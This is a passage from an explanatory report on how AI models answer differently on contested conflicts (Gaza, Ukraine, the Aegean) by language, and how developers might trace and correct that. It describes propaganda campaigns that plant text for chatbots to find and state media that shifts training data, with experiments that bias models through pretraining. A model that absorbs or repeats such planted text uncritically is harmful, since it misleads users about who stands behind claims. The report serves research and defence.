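| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 10.85% |

Many of the rejected notes may be bad, so a low share isn't necessarily a failure. But many false posts go uncorrected. In an investigation of the first month of the war in Gaza, ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center found that about 80% of the 2,000 debunked posts they reviewed had no note, according to *Verified Accounts on X Are Thriving As They Spread Israel-Hamas Conflict Misinformation*. Notes that did appear on false posts about the war typically took seven hours and sometimes as long as 70, according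 to Business Insider's *Elon Musk's pet feature on X took as long as 3 days* (2023).

Those figures are three years old, but the system still misses many false claims on other divisive topics. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that the system missed 93.1% of the false claims about the American midterms in a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation.

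Delay matters less for an assistant because raters can judge sample answers in advance, but they can't do this for new events, such as a massacre that happened this morning.

The bigger problem is that the system may bridge a different disagreement from the one between the two sides of the conflict. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the main division among X's raters looks like left against right, so a note about Gaza can win over Americans of both parties without any Israeli or Palestinian having seen it. They also found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions, and notes on Ukraine were among the most extreme on it. X's models each use only one dimension of disagreement, so they can't represent both divisions at once. A developer who wants agreement between Russians and Ukrainians has to recruit raters from both groups.

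Small languages have too few raters. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated a publication rate of 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate. Paying more Greek raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

### Using AI to find agreement

A model can also write the text that both sides are asked to approve. An early example is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a question. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how much each member would endorse them. The members then criticised a statement, and the system revised it.

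According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents and a version of Chinchilla, a now very old model. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest win, but the AI could work much faster and serve many more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups ended less divided than they began. The first drafts weighted minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised drafts gave them more weight.

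Konya's project is a much harder test than a policy debate among British residents, because its participants came from communities at war. It ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Each of the three groups first held its own discussion, and then about 120 people joined a shared one in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. They submitted statements and voted on each other's. Bridging picked out the most widely accepted statements, GPT-4 models condensed them, and people from both sides reviewed the wording. Everyone then voted on the final text, so a model's mistake couldn't pass as agreement.

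All ten published statements had at least 84% support in every group. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first among their demands to world leaders, and at least 92% of each group agreed with it. The statement with the least support, at 84%, called for an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion. The researchers themselves had avoided the word "occupation" in their account to stay neutral.

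However, the participants were all peacebuilders who had volunteered, the researchers published only some of the results, and there was no control group. The project shows that Israelis and Palestinians who want to agree can do so with a model's help during a war, but not how a random sample from Tel Aviv and Gaza City would vote.

An assistant doesn't usually need the two communities to agree. Volpe, a critic of the Habermas Machine, argues that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Under the mixed rule, Greeks and Turks can both approve of how an answer describes their disagreement without changing their minds. Another option is to choose several statements that together represent the range of opinion in proportion, an approach from research by Fish and colleagues that *Habermolt* (2026) summarises.

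### Pressure on the minority and organised voting

Giving each group equal weight doesn't help much if members of the smaller group stop saying what they think. In September 2022, Community Notes began to reward raters whose votes matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the majority. Controversial topics also got relatively fewer notes. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, so the new rule may not be the only cause. But existing raters shifted more than newcomers did, as you would expect if they were adapting to the rule.

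A developer therefore shouldn't pay or promote raters for agreeing with the result. It can test their attention in other ways, such as by planting a wrong date in an answer or showing them the same answer twice.

Governments and activists also have a reason to organise votes. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that coordinated voters could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each, and X has since added defences. A closed panel with verified members and randomly assigned answers is harder to capture than an open system. But a government could still pressure members it can identify, which is another reason to keep their names confidential.

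### Bland answers and unwelcome facts

"Both peoples have suffered, and both deserve peace" would probably win approval from nearly everyone, but it answers almost none of the questions people ask. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging tends to favour bland statements, because people agree more easily on abstractions than on specifics. They suggest measuring how concrete a statement is and combining that with its approval score. More simply, a developer could list in advance the facts an answer must contain and have raters compare only answers that contain them.

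The more serious limit is that bridging measures acceptance rather than truth. Suppose 95% of Ukrainian raters and 15% of Russian raters approve of an accurate answer about Bucha. The two panels' average approval is 0.55, and subtracting the general mean of 0.40 gives the answer a score of 0.15. The one-sided answer about the Aegean got the same score, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. If the developer required a score of 0.40, the assistant could not say who killed the people in Bucha.

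The panels shouldn't vote on established facts, but they can help choose how to present them. Suppose a second answer also says that Russian troops killed the civilians, and explains how investigators matched satellite images to the places where the bodies lay. It wins over 92% of the Ukrainians and 30% of the Russians, which raises the score to 0.21. The developer should use the second answer, even though its score is well below 0.40. If the only way to win over more Russians is to call the killings "disputed", the developer should accept the lower score.

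## Tracing the cause of a difference and correcting it

When a model gives Greeks and Turks different answers, the cause may be its training text, its post-training or the web pages it finds, and the deployer's instructions can add to the difference. A developer who guesses the cause may spend months retraining the model when the problem is its search engine.

### What state media does to training text

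The best evidence on training text comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). Five of its six studies are about China, where the government writes some articles and has newspapers print them.

The researchers compared about 190 million Chinese-language web pages in CulturaX, a public training dataset, with 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They counted a match when two texts shared many runs of five words. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched, 41 times as many as the dataset has from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

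Companies don't publish what they train on, so the researchers looked for traces of the same text in commercial models. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, a small model from 2023, more pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, other state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or random web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The original model and the version trained on random web pages both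 called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model called it a democracy.

The comparison with other state-controlled news is the most useful part, because it shows that the scripts have an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese coverage of the same events. But Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text before the experiment, so 6,400 articles probably affected it more than they would affect a commercial model.

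To test commercial models, the researchers asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the questions weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. The difference was bigger in larger models. When another model judged the answers, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably when answering in Chinese. These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the main results on the newest models available when the paper came out.

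The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. The researchers asked the models roughly 134 questions about each country, in English and in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to its government than the English one. In countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more so.

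The sample includes both Greece and Türkiye, and both India and Pakistan. It excludes Russia and the Arab countries, presumably because people in so many countries speak Russian and Arabic. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about the two wars that auditors study most.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results could have other explanations, and they base their conclusion on all six studies together. They also acknowledge that they could identify only some of the text the state had influenced, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with the same model trained without state media. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare online and mostly spoken in one country. A government at war usually meets the first two conditions, and Armenian nearly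 meets the third.

### Filtering the text or translating the questions

A developer could remove scripted text before training. Blocking government websites would miss most of it, because only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The developer would have to compare each page's text with known state articles, as the researchers did, which requires a collection of those articles in every relevant language.

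Removing all of it would also go too far, since a model that has never read Russian state media can't explain what Russia's government says. The developer would do better to keep one copy of each article, labelled with its source, and drop the thousands of duplicates. The developer could also add independent journalism. State outlets are often free to read, while many independent papers charge readers, and some are suing AI companies over the use of their work. Paying for the archives of Russian outlets that publish from exile would help balance the Russian text.

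Nobody knows how well this would work in a large model, because training several from scratch on different mixtures of text costs too much for most researchers. Fixing a model after training is also hard. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model.

A company could remove the gap between languages without changing the training text by translating every question into English, having the model answer in English, and translating the answer back. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove the visible difference but not the influence of the training text. In their experiment, the scripted Chinese articles also affected Llama 2's answers in English. Greeks and Turks would get matching answers with whatever slant the English answer had, and auditors who compare languages would find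 no difference.

### Text written for chatbots to find

Waight and colleagues think that state media's influence on models has so far been mostly unintentional. Other campaigns target chatbots deliberately. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites that recycle stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the network has about 182 domains across 74 countries.

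Israel's government has paid for similar work, and some details are public because US law requires firms representing foreign governments to register with the Justice Department. In September 2025 it hired Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. The contract was initially worth $6 million, and the firm has since received over $15 million, according to *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026). The contract promises websites that will deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", as quoted in *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (YAC News, 2026). YAC News is a campaigning outlet that used Claude to research and draft the article, so its conclusions warrant more caution than the contract it quotes.

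In August 2026 another contractor, Piro, began publishing reports from the "Hanover Institute", which looks like an American think tank. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) summarises an investigation in which The Guardian found no address, no named researchers and no sign that the institute legally exists. Most of the reports' headlines are questions that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" One report in the Justice Department's files, *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (Hanover Institute, 2026), is about chatbots themselves. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft reports that Israel has paid Piro $900,000.

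Some of this material would pass a fact-check. Twenty of the 124 reports respond to accusations such as genocide or apartheid by stating that no court has issued a final verdict. That is true of genocide in Gaza, and a good answer should mention it. But someone who reads the same point in a chatbot's answer may not learn who paid for the report behind it or what the report left out.

### How much of it gets through

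In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing them all, and including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The paper's own test of four chatbots with 13 prompts found far fewer repeated falsehoods, and only 8% of the answers linked to a Pravda site.

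Their explanation is that chatbots fall back on such sites when nobody else covers a topic, a gap researchers call a data void. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions that closely matched particular Pravda stories, and none came from questions about widely debunked claims.

Later tests differ a great deal. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the largest, which used questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. The British think tank Demos tested models on claims from one EU-sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the study, Mistral's model confirmed the outlet's false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026)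 describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Test | Questions about | Answers | Share that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Known Kremlin claims | 416 | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news on Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% on the narratives, less on ordinary news |
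| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI | Contested topics that few others cover | 256 | About 70% |

The tests used different models and definitions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But most of the spread makes sense if planted text affects answers mainly on topics that no other sources cover. Propaganda will seldom appear in answers to general questions about Ukraine, but it may well appear when someone asks about an invented scandal in a small town.

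Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible explanations, because a propagandist can create a void by making up an event that no honest journalist has reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. GDI's figure may be closer than Greene and Shapiro's average to the experience of people living through a war, because they often want to know about one village or road that reporters can't reach.

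The evidence on Israel's campaign is thinner. In a test that Drop Site News published in July 2026, the AI search engine Perplexity answered that closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, and its top source was a Clock Tower X website. According to the site's footer, the material comes from a firm working for Israel, but YAC News notes that Perplexity's answer did not indicate this. One answer shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. Wullman's Hebrew article, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026), however, reports that Israeli officials admit the results are far from impressive, despite the millions spent.

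GDI suggests excluding sites that researchers have traced to hostile states. This would stop known sites, but new ones are cheap to set up, and someone has to decide which states count as hostile. In a conflict, the developer should apply the same rule to both governments. The assistant can cite a site that either government funds, as long as it names that government in the same sentence. If that site is the only source for a claim, the assistant should say so, which also warns the user about the void.

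### Search results in Russian and in Latvian

Web search should help with events that a model remembers badly, such as the airstrikes that GPT-3.5 confused with deadlier ones, because the assistant can look up the date and place. However, it may find quite different pages in each language.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, tested this during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Many Latvians speak Russian at home. The researchers collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews, and counted how often they cited sources that hostile states own or influence:

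| Language of the answer | Answers citing such sources |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most of the rest were to Russian state media and institutions operating under their own names. The share didn't rise before the election, as it might have if someone were planting material to influence the vote. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants select sources. Data voids don't explain this result well either, because the citations were most common on well-documented topics, where other sources were available.

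The answers were generally factual, so they didn't usually misinform Russian-speaking voters. But the assistants rarely mentioned that a source was state-owned, and over many questions that could teach people to treat Russian state media like ordinary newspapers. There was a similar problem in Russian for Sweden's 2026 election (20.9%), which suggests that Latvia's own Russian-language media explain only part of it.

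ISD's test on the war in Ukraine found that the topic mattered more than the language of the prompt. Questions about peace talks produced twice as many citations of Russian state sources as questions about refugees, while the online journal Ridl notes that language made only a marginal difference. The two findings are compatible, because ISD tested five western European languages but not Russian. Searches in French and German mostly return the Western press, whereas a search in Russian brings up outlets that the Russian government has spent years building.

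A gap between languages can arise without propaganda, too. Greene and Shapiro also tested questions about how to vote in the 2026 American elections, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish.

An assistant could reduce such gaps by searching in more than one language. If someone in Riga asks in Russian about the election, it could search in Latvian and English too, then answer in Russian from all the results. This takes longer and adds translation errors. It also won't help with an event that nobody has covered properly in any language. Before quoting a death toll, the assistant should check that the page has the same date, place and attacker as the question, and say so if it can't find a match.

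### Instructions and further training

An instruction in the system prompt is the easiest remedy, and a deployer can add one without access to the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) is mainly about a new training method, but it also includes a good test of how well a plain instruction works.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested whether a model can learn to be even-handed from only slanted material. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on articles from four American viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each training prompt labelled its article's viewpoint, so the model could learn to attribute the slant to the label. They then gave the model a label it had never seen, "unbiased", and graded it on Anthropic's 1,350 paired prompts.

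| Version of the model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on slanted articles without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with the labels shuffled | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with the correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No extra training, only the instruction to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The correct labels raised the score by 15 points, and the shuffled labels show that extra words in the prompt don't explain the gain. But the correct labels recovered only a little under half of the points lost through the slanted training. The original model with a plain instruction scored highest, although it refused much more often. Its refusals don't explain its lead, because even if they all came in matching pairs and counted as even-handed, about 80% of the remaining pairs would still be even-handed.

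A developer with a reasonably balanced model should therefore try an instruction first and count refusals in both languages. Labels are more promising where the available text is already slanted, as it may be in many wars. A developer could label Russian state articles as such during training, then ask the model for an answer without that slant. But Harris and colleagues tested only American politics, and they knew the slant of every article because they had specified it. Claude models also wrote the training articles and graded the results, which may have made the method look more effective than it is. In a second experiment, on whether a model agrees with incorrect arithmetic, the method cut false agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% on average but failed in three of nine runs.

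Training on written character traits, which Anthropic uses for Claude, is harder to assess. Anthropic's even-handedness scores are for finished models, so they don't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of the rest of training.

Corrections can also overshoot. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to create images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, and admitted that the system sometimes overcompensated for diversity. A model trained heavily to be balanced about Ukraine could similarly start presenting "both sides" of the Bucha killings.

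### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's answers without retraining it, by altering its internal activity while it writes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov et al., 2025) does this with attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. In outline, researchers record the heads' activity while the model processes statements from two opposed political positions, average the activity for each position, and take the difference between the averages. Adding a multiple of that difference to the heads' activity pushes the model towards one position, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the other.

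They tried this on 256 and on 512 heads, at two strengths, and measured the results with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. The method moved the answers in both directions. It also worked in several languages, which matters because a developer might want to steer only the language that has drifted.

A questionnaire score is a poor guide to whether steering would help in a conflict. The newer *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) also relies on the Political Compass Test, and prompts the model to give its opinion in two or three sentences. Neither of the test's scales has much to do with the Aegean dispute, where Greek socialists and Greek conservatives may agree with each other and disagree with nearly everyone in Türkiye. A developer would need new statements for each dispute. Steering can also affect answers unrelated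 to politics while it is switched on, so the developer has to check ordinary accuracy and fluency. Companies that rent a model usually can't try steering because they have no access to the model's internal activity.

### Why one correction per language fails

If a model's Turkish answers lean towards Türkiye on average, shifting them all the other way by the same amount can make some topics worse. Suppose the answers lean towards the Turkish government by 0.8 on the Aegean and against it by 0.4 on the conflict with the PKK, for an average lean of 0.2 towards the government. Subtracting 0.2 from both scores reduces the lean on the Aegean to 0.6, but increases the lean against the government on the PKK by the same amount, also to 0.6.

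Real models seem to behave much like this one. In the test by Amayuelas and colleagues, most of the language effect depended on the topic, so a perfect correction for each language would have removed only about 14% of that effect.

When answers in two languages differ, the developer should correct both against the evidence rather than change one to match the other. The other answer may also be wrong, as GPT-3.5's Arabic death tolls were.

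### A repair from start to finish

In this invented example, two coastguard boats collide near a disputed islet in the Aegean. Investigators haven't yet established which boat caused the collision. A news company's assistant blames the Turkish boat when asked in Greek, and the Greek boat when asked in Turkish.

The developer starts by reproducing the difference. She asks the question 20 times in each language, in new sessions, using two independent translations. The assistant blames the Turkish boat in 17 of the Greek answers and the Greek boat in 16 of the Turkish ones, so chance doesn't explain the difference. She saves every page the assistant retrieved, because the same search may return different pages later.

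Next she isolates the cause by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Test | Likely cause if the difference disappears |
|---|---|
| Give the assistant the same saved pages in both languages | Search results |
| Remove the system prompt | The deployer's instructions |
| Read the answer before the final filter | The filter |
| Use the model as it was before post-training | Post-training |

If the difference remains after all four tests, the training text is the most likely cause. The last test is the hardest to run because the company that trained the model may be the only one with the version from before post-training, and that version tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. A difference can also have two causes, in which case each test may reduce the difference without removing it.

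Given the same pages for both languages, the assistant answers that the cause is unknown 18 times out of 20 in each. The developer concludes that the search caused the difference between the languages. Greek searches had returned Greek newspapers that quoted the Greek coastguard, and Turkish searches had returned Turkish newspapers that quoted the Turkish coastguard.

She changes only the search, which now looks for pages in Greek, Turkish and English whatever language the user writes in. If she had rewritten the system prompt on the same day, she wouldn't be able to tell which change had helped.

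Then she tests again in both languages, with the original question and 50 others about Greece and Türkiye that she hadn't used during the repair. She also runs questions on unrelated topics, such as football, tax and medicine, and compares the assistant's accuracy, refusals and speed with the old version's. In each language, the assistant now blames one boat in only two of 20 answers. But some of its Turkish answers about medicine have got worse, because they cite English pages that recommend drugs not sold in Türkiye. She limits the wider search to questions about disputes between the two countries and runs all the tests again.
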